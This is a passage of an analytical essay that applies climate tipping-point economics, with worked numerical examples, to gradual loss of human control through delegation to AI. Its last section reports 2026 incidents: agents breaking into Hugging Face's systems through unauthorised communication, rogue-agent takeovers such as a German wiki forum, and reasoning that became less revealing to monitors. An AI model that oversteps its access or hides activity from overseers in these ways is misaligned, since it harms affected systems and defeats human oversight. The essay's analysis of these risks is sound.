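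Climate economists usually measure caution in the second way. A carbon tax sets the least a tonne of emissions must be worth to its emitter, so the extra caution due to a tipping point is the amount it adds to the best tax. Lemoine and Traeger worked out where that amount comes from. Their method applies to any threshold, including one in delegation to AI, but their percentages depend on features of the climate that delegation does not share.

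### What a threshold adds to the cost of a step

Lemoine and Traeger describe the future with two value functions. V₀(Q) is the value of everything from now on if the planner has reached level Q safely and chooses as well as possible from there. V₁(Q) is the corresponding value once she has crossed the threshold. Without the random shocks in their model, the two functions are

V₁(Q) = max [u + βV₁(Q′)]

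V₀(Q) = max [u + β((1 − h)V₀(Q′) + hV₁(Q′))].

Here u is the benefit in the current period, Q′ is the level in the next period, β is the discount factor, which sets how much the next period counts, and h is the chance of crossing the threshold between Q and Q′. "Max" means the planner picks the action with the highest total. Crossing is permanent, so the equation for V₁ does not contain V₀. Lemoine and Traeger can therefore solve the first equation on its own and put the answer into the second.

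The loss from crossing, L, is the gap between V₀ and V₁. Differentiating the second equation gives the cost of a slightly larger step. Apart from discounting, it is

−dV₀/dQ′ + (dh/dQ′)(V₀ − V₁) + h(dV₀/dQ′ − dV₁/dQ′).

The first term is the harm that a higher level does to the future if this step does not cross the threshold. The second, the marginal hazard effect, is the added probability of crossing from a larger step, multiplied by L. The third, the differential welfare impact, reflects that a higher level may do more or less harm after crossing than before.

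Suppose the ministry raises delegation from 0.2 to 0.3, and crossing the threshold would make it lose 60 units at 0.3 and one more unit for every 0.01 beyond that. Each extra unit of delegation raises the chance of crossing by 1/1.8, so the marginal hazard effect is 60/1.8, or 33.3. The step has a 5.6 per cent chance of crossing and the loss grows by 100 per unit of delegation, so the differential welfare impact is 5.6. With smaller steps, the differential welfare impact shrinks in proportion to each step's chance of crossing, while the marginal hazard effect stays about the same. For a very small step, only the marginal hazard effect is left, and it is the expected loss in the ministry's stopping rule.

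The differential welfare impact can also make people less careful. Lemoine and Traeger give the example of a heavily indebted country whose next loan might frighten investors and permanently raise its interest rates. In 2011, eurozone leaders negotiated a reduction in the debt Greece had to repay. Another country that expects the same treatment has less to fear from borrowing more. Similarly, a ministry might delegate too much to AI if it expected the treasury to pay for any failure.

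In their climate model, the differential welfare impact in the current period is insignificant. The marginal hazard effect in that period matters more. Because the planet warms slowly, today's emissions raise the risk of crossing the threshold in later periods, and this accounts for the largest part of the extra tax. Delegation can also have delayed effects. If the ministry signs a ten-year contract and closes its training college, it makes later transfers more likely. An assessor who counts only the hazard of the current step will miss this added risk.

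### What the climate models found

In a 2012 working paper, Lemoine and Traeger consider two kinds of tipping point. One strengthens the feedbacks that amplify warming, so that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 4, 5 or 6°C instead of 3°C. The other makes oceans, soils and forests absorb less carbon dioxide, cutting the rate at which it leaves the air by 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

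Without a tipping point, the best tax in 2015 is about $10 per tonne. The strongest feedback tipping point raises it to $13.50, and the strongest carbon sink tipping point raises it to $14. These rounded figures imply increases of 35 and 40 per cent, slightly below the "up to 45%" in the paper's abstract. Peak warming falls from 3.3°C to 2.8–3.0°C with the feedback tipping point and to 3.0–3.2°C with the carbon sink tipping point.

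In the abstract of the version published in 2014, Lemoine and Traeger again report that peak warming falls by up to 0.5°C and that tipping points raise the tax more strongly over time. They give no percentage there for the near-term tax, so the 45 per cent figure comes from the working paper. Anyone who needs the published equivalent can rerun the model with the files in their *Replication data for: Watch Your Step* (2014).

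Adding more tipping points produces larger effects. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Tipping the Climate Dominoes*, combined the feedback and carbon sink tipping points with a third that makes economic damage rise faster with temperature. Together, the three raised the best tax in 2015 from $5.70 to $11 per tonne. Modelled separately, they added $1.50, $1.10 and $2.40, which sum to nearly the full increase. The published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), also reports that the tax nearly doubles, and that tipping points raise the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by nearly 150 per cent.

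Part of the difference between the near doubling and the 45 per cent comes from the starting point. The standard climate model that Lemoine and Traeger used already includes some extra damage as a rough allowance for catastrophes. They removed this allowance before adding the three tipping points, which lowered the tax without tipping points. The increase of $5.30 would be 53 per cent of the $10 in their earlier paper.

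*Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (2016) reports a far larger increase in the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more tonne of CO2, from $15 to $116. The increase reflects both the tipping points and assumptions about how much policymakers dislike risk. In that model, passing some tipping points makes others more likely, whereas in *Tipping the Climate Dominoes* they affect one another only through temperature and its consequences. If losing control in one domain makes it harder to keep control elsewhere, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, adding up separate estimates for each domain would understate the caution needed.

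The kind of harm also matters. In *Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend Off Climate Catastrophes*, tipping lowers the productivity of the whole economy. Naked Capitalism's *Climate Tipping Requires Precautionary Accumulation of Capital and an Additional Price* (2014) reports that in such a model the social cost of carbon rises from $15 to $55 if each extra tonne in the air adds equally to the hazard, and to $71 if later tonnes add more. Of the $71, $6 is for ordinary damage and $52 is for making the catastrophe less likely.

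The planner in this model also saves more, to be better prepared if the catastrophe comes. The ministry could also prepare, for example by keeping paper records and a reserve of trained staff. If these reduced L, the harm from a crossing, from 60 to 40, its plan would be worth 25.0 units instead of 18.6, so it should be willing to give up as much as about 6.3 units for them. It should then also delegate more, stopping at 0.694 instead of 0.578, which would raise its chance of crossing the threshold from 29 to 35 per cent.

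*Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021) gives the broadest estimate, which is also one of the smallest. The researchers put eight tipping points from earlier studies into one model and ran it 10,000 times. Including the tipping points raised the average social cost of carbon by 24.5 per cent, from $52 to $65. When they also varied the main assumptions, the average increase was 42.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from about zero to 186 per cent, and the cost at least doubled in roughly a tenth of the runs.

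This is only a rough measure of what a threshold adds, because several of the eight processes, such as the thawing of permafrost, are gradual, and two of them slightly reduce the cost of carbon. The estimate also leaves out harms that nobody has yet put into an economic model. For example, the loss of the Amazon rainforest adds only 0.1 per cent because the model counts only the carbon it would release. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Keen et al.*, agree that their figures are probably too low for reasons of this kind. An assessment of delegation would have the same fault if it priced service failures but left out the loss of political influence because nobody had priced it.

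### Having a threshold and not knowing where it is

All these estimates compare a world that may tip with one that cannot, so they don't show how much of the caution comes from not knowing where the threshold is. In the running example, a ministry that knew the location would stop at the threshold, or at 1 if the threshold was higher. Its stopping level would average 0.75 over the uniform belief from 0 to 2. The existence of a threshold therefore lowers the stopping level by 0.25 on average, and not knowing its location lowers it by a further 0.172.

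| L | Return demanded of the first step | Total fall in the stopping level | Part due to having a threshold | Part due to not knowing where it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.171 | 0.25 | −0.079 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.422 | 0.25 | 0.172 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.618 | 0.25 | 0.368 |
| 200 | 100 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

L affects the ministry's choice only when the ministry doesn't know where the threshold is. When L is below about 31, not knowing makes the ministry less cautious. It would stop at a threshold whose location it knew, but it accepts some risk of crossing an unknown one because the loss is small compared with the gains beyond it.

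Titton (2026), in *The Uncertainty Premium of Climate Tipping Points*, makes a similar comparison for the climate, between complete information about the tipping point and uncertainty so deep that it is hard to assign any probabilities. The uncertainty raises the social cost of carbon by 12 to 50 per cent. For tipping points below 2.5°C of warming, that is an extra $20 to $40 per tonne. Discovering the tipping point early reduces this premium by only 9 per cent.

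### When more uncertainty means less caution

The running example can test whether knowing less about a threshold calls for more caution. In the table, S is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 − d to 1 + d, so raising d widens the range while keeping the average at 1. For any d above zero, there is an even chance that no threshold lies within reach, so widening the range changes only where a threshold might be.

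| d | Possible locations of S | Stopping level | Chance of crossing on the way | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exactly 1 | 1 | 0% | 50.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 | 0% | 48.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 37.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.469 | 6% | 32.3 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.578 | 29% | 18.6 |

As d grows, caution first rises and then falls. It is greatest when d is about 0.55 and the ministry stops at 0.45. A wider range brings the nearest possible threshold closer, which favors stopping earlier, but it also spreads the same probability more thinly, so each step is less likely to cross the threshold. When d is 0.2, the first step beyond 0.8 has an expected loss of 150 and a gain of 20 per unit of delegation, so the ministry stops at 0.8, the highest level it knows to be safe. When d is 0.6, the first step beyond 0.4 has an expected loss of 50 and a gain of 60, so the ministry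 starts to take risks. Diekert also notes that an unknown threshold can lead to either a safe minimum standard or less precaution, depending on how the cost of control compares with the reduction in risk.

The last column keeps falling even where the stopping level rises. A ministry with d at 1 stops at a higher level than one with d at 0.6 because holding back would add less to its safety, but it is still much worse off.

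Brozović and Schlenker (2007), in *Resilience, Uncertainty, and the Role of Economics in Ecosystem Management*, found the same rise and fall in a different setting. Their manager chooses how much pollution to release into a system such as a lake, which deteriorates above a threshold but can recover. If she is sure that the lake will stay just below the threshold, she gains nothing by cutting pollution further. If she is somewhat uncertain, a further cut is worthwhile because it makes crossing less likely. If the threshold could be almost anywhere, the same cut hardly changes the chance of crossing, so she makes a smaller one. The result holds both for uncertainty about the threshold and for random variation in the lake.

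Tsur and Zemel found that greater uncertainty about the threshold's location always makes a manager more careful. Brozović and Schlenker explain that this is because more uncertainty means a higher hazard in such models. In the running example, however, a wider range of possible thresholds raises the hazard at levels that used to be safe and lowers it at levels that were already dangerous, so the effect depends on the ministry's current level.

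This can explain some disagreements between officials. Brozovic and Schlenker (2011), in *Optimal management of an ecosystem with an unknown threshold*, point out that some regulators want to cut pollution until they know more, while others want to avoid costly cuts until they know more. Both can be reasoning correctly from their own beliefs if they share the same aims and model but differ in how uncertain they are. Three advisers to the ministry who agreed on L, on the gains and on an average threshold of 1 could recommend stopping at 0.8, 0.469 and 0.578. "We know very little" therefore supports neither side until someone specifies how much probability that uncertainty puts on the levels the ministry is about to enter.

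### Distrusting the probabilities

A planner may also doubt the probabilities. She might accept a known 5 per cent risk more readily than one that experts have guessed to be 5 per cent, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. Lemoine and Traeger represent it by passing V₀ and V₁ through a concave function before averaging them, which gives extra weight to the bad outcome. They apply this function only to uncertainty about the threshold, which the planner knows little about, and treat ordinary variation in temperature as a familiar risk.

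Ambiguity aversion makes a planner more willing to keep a small hazard small, but less willing to reduce a hazard that is already large. If her concave function is −exp(−V/60) and L is 60, she would give up 9.5 units to prevent the chance of crossing from rising from 0 to 10 per cent, but only 5.3 to prevent a rise from 50 to 60 per cent. Without ambiguity aversion, she would give up 6 units in both cases. Lemoine and Traeger explain that someone who expects the bad outcome anyway would prefer to keep her resources for dealing with it. With this function, aversion adds caution when the hazard is below about 42 per cent.

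Ambiguity aversion often reduces the differential welfare impact in the climate model, which complicates this. But the yearly hazard is low and aversion has a stronger influence on the marginal hazard effect, so it always raises the tax, though modestly. Going from no ambiguity aversion to extreme aversion raises the 2015 tax by 6 per cent for the middle version of either tipping point. The 2050 tax rises by 12 per cent with the feedback tipping point and 7 per cent with the carbon sink one.

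Ambiguity aversion can matter substantially for AI. Lemoine and Traeger show that, when the hazard is small, the added caution is roughly proportional to the loss from crossing the threshold, which may be much larger for a loss of control than for one climate tipping point. The official in the example would treat each very small step as if L were 103, and she would stop at 0.368 instead of 0.578. She should check, though, that she hasn't already raised her estimate of the hazard because she distrusts the experts, since she would then be counting the same doubt twice.

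The effect of ambiguity aversion also depends on what the planner is unsure about. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* describes a model in which the best policy cuts emissions by 51.5 per cent when the planner has no ambiguity aversion. The cut rises to 56.9 per cent when the planner is averse to ambiguity about how strongly the climate responds, and to 54.1 per cent when the ambiguity is about economic damage. It falls to 48.8 per cent when the ambiguity is about the cost of cutting emissions. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, also treat uncertainty as acting through several channels in examining when and why it leads to more proactive policies. A minister who is mainly worried about the unknown downsides of refusing AI could use ambiguity aversion to argue for delegating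 more.

### Why the climate percentages do not carry over to AI

Raising the ministry's required return by 45 per cent, as in the 2012 working paper, is quick, but it sets L, the value placed on losing control, without the assessor considering it. The implied L depends on the ordinary costs of delegation, such as wrong decisions, which the running example has already subtracted from the gain. If these costs are 20 per unit, a 45 per cent increase adds 9. At the start, where the hazard rate is one half, this amounts to assuming that L is 18. If ordinary costs were 60, the same percentage would imply an L of 54.

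The base can also change over time. Cai and Lontzek (2019) found in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* that the social cost of carbon varies significantly as economic and climate conditions change.

The more important difference is what people can do after crossing the threshold. Lemoine and Traeger's V₁ already accounts for the planner's best response. When the feedback tipping point occurs in their model, she sharply cuts emissions. If it occurs early, while the air still contains relatively little carbon dioxide, these cuts prevent much of the extra warming.

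*Tipping the Climate Dominoes* gives an idea of what the ability to respond to a tipping point is worth. In one scenario, policymakers follow a moderate climate policy and switch to the best one as soon as the climate tips. This costs $2.7 trillion more than following the best policy from the beginning. If they fail to respond properly to the first tipping point and react only to the second, the extra cost rises by $1.2 trillion, to $3.9 trillion.

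People who have lost control to AI might be unable to make any such response. If so, they no longer choose the action, and the "max" must be removed from the equation for V₁. V₁ is then the value people get from decisions they cannot change. Unless those decisions match the ones they would have chosen, V₁ is lower than it would be for a planner still in charge, and L is larger. The climate results assume that the planner stays in charge, so even a perfectly accurate climate model could not be used to estimate L for AI.

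Lemoine and Traeger discuss a closer parallel, a ruling elite that takes its country's wealth for itself. The more it takes, the greater the risk of an uprising that ends its rule. If the elite would lose both its power and its wealth in an uprising, it has more to lose and will generally take less risk. But it may expect to lose power and keep the money it has already taken. If money can make up for lost power, each extra million is worth more to the elite after an uprising than before. The elite then has a reason to take more while it still rules, which makes an uprising more likely.

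In gradual loss of control, people are in the position of the elite. Those who expect to lose everything have the strongest reason to hold back. An owner of AI companies who expects to stay rich whoever makes the decisions has less reason to, and might even speed up delegation to become rich enough in time. That plan works only if property rights still protect people who can no longer enforce them, which Kulveit and colleagues give reason to doubt. An assessment for the public should therefore not base its estimate of L on the people who gain most from delegation.

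### Choosing a value for L

L could be small, or even negative, because an AI that nobody could overrule might still run hospitals and courts better than people do. The threshold would then be no reason to hold back. But if people relied on this and were wrong, they could not correct the mistake. An assessor can account for the chance that L is small or negative by giving that outcome a probability and including it in the average.

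The stopping rule uses the average loss, which can be far from the most likely one. Suppose an assessor thinks the loss from losing control has a 70 per cent chance of being 20 units, a 25 per cent chance of being 100 and a 5 per cent chance of being 1,000. The average is 89, and more than half of it comes from the least likely case. With U at 2, the ministry should stop at 0.432. If the assessor had used only the most likely loss, she would have recommended stopping at 0.829.

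In Dietz and colleagues' climate results, too, a small number of very bad runs raised the average well above the median. When they assumed a strong dislike of risk, tipping points increased the average social cost of carbon by 58.2 per cent, but the median increase was only 22 per cent.

The recommendation for the ministry is just as sensitive to the worst case. If the probability of the worst case rises from 5 to 15 per cent and the probability of the mildest falls to 60 per cent, the average loss becomes 187 units and the stopping level drops to 0.044. At 17 per cent, with the mildest case at 58 per cent, the average loss passes 200 and the ministry should not start. Surveys and models are currently too imprecise to distinguish a probability of 5 per cent from one of 17 per cent for an outcome of this kind. An assessor who reports a single stopping level therefore hides the most important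 judgement, which is how likely the worst case is. She should show the minister the stopping level for several values of L, with the reasons for thinking each one likely.

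## Allowing for a threshold that may already have been crossed

In the basic model, a ministry that has reached a delegation level of 0.75 without harm can stay there safely, because crossing the threshold would have caused harm at once. If harm can take years to appear, its absence so far is much weaker evidence of safety. The ministry may have crossed the threshold at 0.4 even though everyone still considers its service a success.

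Biologists call this problem extinction debt, a term Liski and Salanié mention. Clearing part of a forest may doom a species even if its last members live on for decades, so finding them in a survey does not show that the remaining forest is large enough.

Gradual loss of control is likely to become visible late for similar reasons. People find out whether they can take a decision back from the AI only by trying, and they have little reason to try while the service works. Old skills and habits also outlast the conditions that produced them. Caseworkers who trained before the AI arrived may stay for another twenty years, and officials who once depended on claimants' goodwill may keep treating them well for a while after that dependence ends. Auditors and journalists might notice the change, unless they rely on the same AI.

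The harm that matters here is that the ministry could not correct a failure. Some failures would be obvious within days, such as an AI that stopped paying people their benefits, but if the ministry can correct them, that is evidence that it still has control.

### How much risk past steps leave behind

Liski and Salanié separate crossing the threshold from the harm that follows. The crossing happens when delegation first exceeds S. The harm comes after a random delay, and the planner can observe only the harm. The "legacy of the past" is their term for the probability that past steps have already crossed the threshold, given that no harm has appeared.

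They assume that if a crossing has not yet caused harm, the chance that it will do so in the next year is the same no matter how long ago it happened. If the average delay is ten years, that chance is about 9.5 per cent.

Suppose the ministry jumped from 0 to 0.5 in one step. With U at 2, it had a 25 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. If it crossed, there is a 37 per cent chance that the harm is still hidden ten years later. Ten years without visible harm can therefore come about in two ways: the ministry never crossed (75 per cent), or it crossed and the harm is still to come (37 per cent of 25 per cent, or 9.2 per cent). The legacy is 9.2/(75 + 9.2), or 10.9 per cent. It would have been 23.2 per cent after one year, and would be 4.3 per cent after twenty.

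For a series of steps, the assessor treats each stretch of the path separately. She takes the original probability that the threshold lay in that stretch and multiplies it by exp(−λa), where a is the number of years since the ministry passed it and λ is one divided by the average delay. Adding up the results gives C, the probability of a crossing that is still silent. If Q is the highest level reached so far, the legacy is

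π = C / (1 − F(Q) + C).

The legacy depends on how the ministry reached its present level, as well as on the level itself.

| How the ministry reached 0.5 | Legacy today |
|---|---|
| One jump, ten years ago | 10.9% |
| Steady increase over the past ten years | 17.4% |
| One jump, one year ago | 23.2% |

Reaching a given level of delegation quickly therefore leaves more unresolved risk than reaching it slowly. Guillouet and Martimort likewise compare a stock that rose early and then barely changed with one that rose sharply recently. Survival is good evidence of safety in the first case but almost none in the second. Most delegation to current AI systems has happened in the past few years, so people's experience with them is closer to the second case.

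Delegating nothing more no longer removes all danger either. A ministry with a legacy of 23.2 per cent would still have a 2.2 per cent chance of harm within the next year. This danger, unlike a state hazard, falls as years pass without harm.

All these figures depend on the average delay, which nobody knows for AI. An assessor who thought averages of two years and thirty years equally likely would put the legacy at 10.8 per cent after ten quiet years, almost the same as before. After twenty quiet years, the legacy would be 7.9 per cent instead of 4.3, because a crossing that has gone so long without visible harm almost certainly has the longer average delay. The yearly chance of harm appearing may also not be constant. If no harm could appear until the older caseworkers retired, fifteen years after the jump, ten quiet years would be no evidence against a crossing, and the legacy would still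 be 25 per cent.

### Triggering harm and making it worse

A further small step can do damage in two ways. If the ministry has not yet crossed the threshold, the step may take it across. If it has already crossed, the step cannot trigger anything new, but it may make the coming harm worse, for example because fewer caseworkers will be left when it arrives. Liski and Salanié weigh these dangers by the legacy. In the notation of the running example, the ministry should stop where

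g(Q) = λ/(λ + ρ) × [(1 − π)h(Q)L(Q) + πL′(Q)].

Here g(Q) is again the marginal gain and h(Q) the hazard rate. L(Q) is the loss if delegation is at Q when the harm appears, L′(Q) is how fast that loss grows with delegation, and ρ is the discount rate. The fraction in front discounts the loss because the harm appears after a delay. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and an average delay of ten years, the fraction is 0.1/0.13, or about 0.77. With no delay, the fraction is 1 and the legacy is zero, which gives the stopping rule of the basic model.

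The condition explains why economists using different models have given conflicting advice. Some assume a catastrophe is already certain to come, which sets π at 1 and leaves only the danger of making it worse. Others assume that crossing the threshold causes harm instantly, which sets π at 0 and leaves only the danger of triggering the catastrophe. Liski and Salanié calculate the target for each extreme, and their two theorems depend on which target is higher.

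### When going back would not reduce the loss

Suppose the loss L is 60, regardless of the level of delegation when the harm appears. A loss of 60 that arrives after an average of ten years counts as only 46.2 today, so a ministry that knew it had not crossed the threshold would have a target of 0.656, compared with 0.578 in the basic model. A ministry that knew it had crossed would have a target of 1, because the loss would come anyway and it might as well collect all the savings in the meantime.

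Between these extremes, the case for going further is stronger when the legacy is larger. The ministry adds to its legacy as it moves, so the level at which it stops depends on how fast it can move.

| Speed of delegation, starting from 0 | Legacy on stopping | Stopping level |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely slow | close to 0% | 0.656 |
| 0.02 a year | 12.9% | 0.693 |
| 0.1 a year | 29.4% | 0.741 |
| All at once | 38.5% | 0.769 |

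If the loss is fixed, the calculation even favours moving quickly. When harm is already on its way, a pause only gives up benefits that the ministry could have enjoyed before the harm arrived.

Liski and Salanié call this attitude fatalism and show that a consistent planner can hold it. In their pandemic example, too many infections may make the health system collapse, and the planner cares more about production than about deaths. She would stop at 50 infections (on the model's scale) if she knew no collapse was on its way, and at 110 if she knew one was. They get a more extreme result when they treat the climate as a carbon budget of unknown size. If cutting emissions does little to soften the catastrophe and the legacy is above a critical value, the best plan is to keep emitting without limit, which makes the catastrophe certain.

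### When going back would reduce the loss

The advice changes if less delegation means less harm. If L is 30 + 60Q, it is still 60 at a delegation level of 0.5 but grows by 6 for every further 0.1. The target is then 0.538 if the ministry has certainly crossed the threshold and 0.623 if it certainly has not.

A ministry that has never delegated above 0.623 should eventually reach that level, provided no harm appears on the way. The legacy can affect only the path to that level, because it fades to nothing if delegation stays constant for long enough. A ministry that has already gone above 0.623 should end up back at the highest level it has reached and never exceed it. If its legacy is large, it should reduce delegation first.

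For example, a ministry that jumped from 0 to 0.75 a year ago has a legacy of 35 per cent. If it can adjust delegation quickly and at no cost, it should cut delegation to 0.676, then raise it gradually as the quiet years pass, reaching 0.75 again about eight years after the jump. A ministry that made the same jump twenty years ago has a legacy of 7.5 per cent and should stay at 0.75. Under the basic model, both ministries should stay at 0.75.

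In this example the retreat is worth only about 0.02 units a year at first, so even a small drawback to moving would cancel the benefit. A loss that rises more steeply with Q makes the retreat worthwhile. If L were 120Q, which also equals 60 when Q is 0.5, the recently expanded ministry should go back to 0.352. That would be worth about 0.5 units a year at first, and the ministry should not return to 0.75 until nineteen years after the jump.

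Liski and Salanié find the same pattern in a pandemic when the planner puts more weight on lives. The planner begins with a strict lockdown, relaxes it as the feared collapse fails to happen, and eventually lets infections return to their earlier level. A larger legacy makes the lockdown longer. In 2020 Sweden chose looser rules than Finland and Norway, although the three countries had similar values and hospitals. Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy could explain the difference, since Sweden's state epidemiologist thought the virus could not be contained. They offer this interpretation after the fact, and differences in law or in who advised the government could also explain the contrast.

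OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small retreat of this kind. The company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI then built new tests and closer monitoring, and restored limited access. Unlike the planner, the company was reacting to failures it had already seen, and it used the pause to improve its safeguards instead of only waiting.

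### Which case AI resembles

A large legacy can be a reason to delegate more or to delegate less, depending on how steeply L rises with delegation. In the running example, if L is 60 at a delegation level of 0.5, the advice changes when each further 0.1 of delegation adds about 4.8 units to the loss. A large legacy favors more delegation if the increase is smaller than that and less delegation if it is larger. An assessor who estimates only the size of L cannot tell which case applies.

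For a single office, the loss probably does rise steeply, because an office that still decides more claims by hand has more people who can keep payments going when the AI has to be switched off. Retreat would help such an office even if the trouble had already begun.

The case is harder to make for a whole society, which may be unable to retreat at all after crossing the threshold. The harm would then be the same whatever people would have chosen, and the model with a fixed loss, taken literally, would imply that they should delegate more.

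That advice leaves out the possibility of testing whether the threshold has been crossed. In Liski and Salanié's model, the planner learns about a past crossing only from the harm itself. But if crossing means being unable to take decisions back, trying to take some back can reveal whether it has happened. If the attempt succeeds, the ministry has evidence that it still has control, as it would after a withdrawal test. If it fails, the ministry finds out before the harm has fully developed and can ask for outside help while some is still available.

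Trying a retreat from 0.75 to 0.578 for one year would give up only about 0.17 units, plus the cost of the changeover, compared with 5.8 units for a permanent retreat at a discount rate of 3 per cent. A successful attempt would not prove that the country could take back everything, because one ministry may be able to take back its claims even if the country could not take back its banks or its army.

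Fatalism is also risky because it can be self-fulfilling. Someone who wrongly believes the threshold has been crossed, and delegates more as a result, may then cross it. Delegating further is justified only if we are confident that retreating would not reduce the loss, and people have not tested this for most services. Retreating first and returning cautiously is the better default where the legacy is large and retreating has few drawbacks.

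### Why surviving can be a reason for more care

Guillouet and Martimort find that a year without a catastrophe can be a reason for more care, though officials often treat it as permission to go a little further. In their model, the stock can only grow. Passing the tipping point raises the chance of a catastrophe in each period from zero to a fixed level, and the planner cannot tell that this has happened. They identify two reasons for restraint.

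One reason for restraint is irreversibility. Every action uses up some of the distance to the tipping point and nothing restores it, so a planner would hold back even if she knew exactly where the point was. The other reason is that as time passes without a catastrophe, it becomes more likely that the tipping point still lies ahead. Guillouet and Martimort call this "good news", and it makes restraint more worthwhile because the planner is more likely to have something left to protect.

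In their numerical example, there is a 90 per cent chance that the planner passed the tipping point before she started. Otherwise, the tipping point is at a stock of 10. If she ignored the future, she would act at a rate of 2. She starts at about 1.85 because restraint is probably pointless, while a planner who knows that the tipping point is at 10 starts at about 0.59. After roughly five periods without a catastrophe, the chance that she has already passed the tipping point has fallen to about 6 per cent. From then on, she acts more cautiously than the other planner until the stock reaches 10.

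Once she is certain that she has passed the tipping point, she stops holding back altogether. As in the ministry's fixed-loss example, this fatalism arises because nothing done after the tipping point can make the catastrophe less likely or less severe. A ministry with a fixed loss should also become more careful as its legacy fades, because a small legacy no longer justifies going beyond 0.656.

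### Watching for signs of a threshold

The ministry would not have to rely on silence if it could detect an approaching threshold directly. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point. Scientists call this critical slowing down. A disturbance that fades slowly still affects the next measurement, so one sign of the slowdown is a rise in autocorrelation, the degree to which each measurement resembles the one before it.

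*Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) tested such signals on drones, where loss of control means that the aircraft becomes unstable. The researchers damaged the propeller blades in stages and recorded 247 flights. The drone consistently lost control at about 30 per cent damage, and occasionally at 15 per cent in demanding conditions. At 10 per cent, it flew almost exactly as well as an undamaged drone because its control software compensated for the damage, but the autocorrelation of its rotor speeds had already begun to rise.

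This resembles the main worry about delegation, that a service may perform normally because the AI hides the decline in the people around it. However, the signal was weak when it would have been most useful. A drone with 10 per cent damage gave a higher reading than an undamaged one 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. At 15 per cent damage the figure was 76 per cent, but by then the drone was sometimes already losing control.

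Van Beers and colleagues add that engineers cannot tell from the signal how far away the threshold is or what is causing the problem. They also need a healthy baseline and have to know which variable to measure. The ministry could track how quickly backlogs and error rates return to normal after a software fault or a wave of sick leave. But it would need records from before the AI arrived, and it would have far fewer measurements than a drone. With three years of monthly figures, a typical estimate of autocorrelation has a margin of error of about ±0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, enough to hide a substantial change.

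*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), a review, notes that conventional warning signals often miss tipping caused by the speed of a change rather than its size, and suggests that AI could help detect such cases. If the danger from delegation comes mainly from handing over decisions faster than institutions can adapt, the warning sign of slow recovery might never appear in the data.

Warning time can also be short when one system drives another. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, studied a slow system that drives a faster one. If the slow system tips, warnings about the faster one typically come only while that tipping is in progress, even if the original pressure had been building for much longer. For example, a country's supply of trained officials might decline over decades and then collapse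 within a few years. A benefits office that depends on that supply would have only those few years of warning.

Even a fairly good signal leaves the ministry uncertain whether it has crossed the threshold. Suppose a test raises an alarm in 60 per cent of cases where the ministry has crossed the threshold and in 20 per cent of cases where it has not. If the legacy (the probability that the ministry has already crossed the threshold) starts at 10.9 per cent, an alarm raises it to 27 per cent and no alarm lowers it to 5.8 per cent.

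*Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction*, by Tankov and De Angelis, works out the best climate policy when detection is noisy in this way. They assume people are reluctant to cut emissions before a tipping point occurs but want to avoid the physical risks that follow it. The best policy then alternates between strong and weak periods as the perceived chance of having tipped rises and falls.

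The ministry at 0.75 could face the same alternation. When L is 30 + 60Q, the ministry should retreat if its legacy is above about 21 per cent. From a legacy of 15 per cent, an alarm in the same test would raise the figure to 35 per cent, so the ministry should retreat, while no alarm would lower it to 8 per cent, so it should stay. Reversals like these can be the right response to changing evidence, even if they look indecisive. They are practical only if they are easy to make, and a ministry that dismissed its caseworkers after each reassuring result would soon be unable to retreat when the next alarm came.

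### What the agent incidents of 2026 can show

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of the unauthorised communication behind the breach to 12 May. One team saw some of this communication in late May, but the people who handled a related incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. A security alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first sign, led to the investigation that uncovered the activity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported that staff did not notice the behaviour for weeks.

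Other cases took longer to find. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The four most recently published all dated from June, and the company learned of three of them only in August or September.

These incidents are good evidence that serious misbehaviour by AI can go unnoticed for months, even in a company with strong technical skills and full access to its own records. A month with no detected misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that agents behaved well in that month. Detection may also come to take longer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found a substantial decline in how much the written reasoning of its Astra model can reveal about possible misbehaviour.

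These lags, though, are not a sound basis for estimating the average delay in Liski and Salanié's model, because people can measure the lag only for incidents they have found, and they find those with short lags first. If the true average were ten years, the cases found within a year of happening would have an average lag of 5.9 months. If it were one year, that figure would be 5.0 months. The main difference would be in the share of cases still hidden after a year, about 90 per cent with the ten-year average and 37 per cent with the one-year average, and that share cannot be worked out from a list of known incidents.

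The number of incidents is no better a measure of how fast the danger is growing. Forlini's earlier report, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026), describes the first cases published under a new disclosure policy, so part of the increase comes from the start of reporting. OpenAI also chooses which incidents to disclose. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company left out a case in which agents took over a German wiki forum, because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

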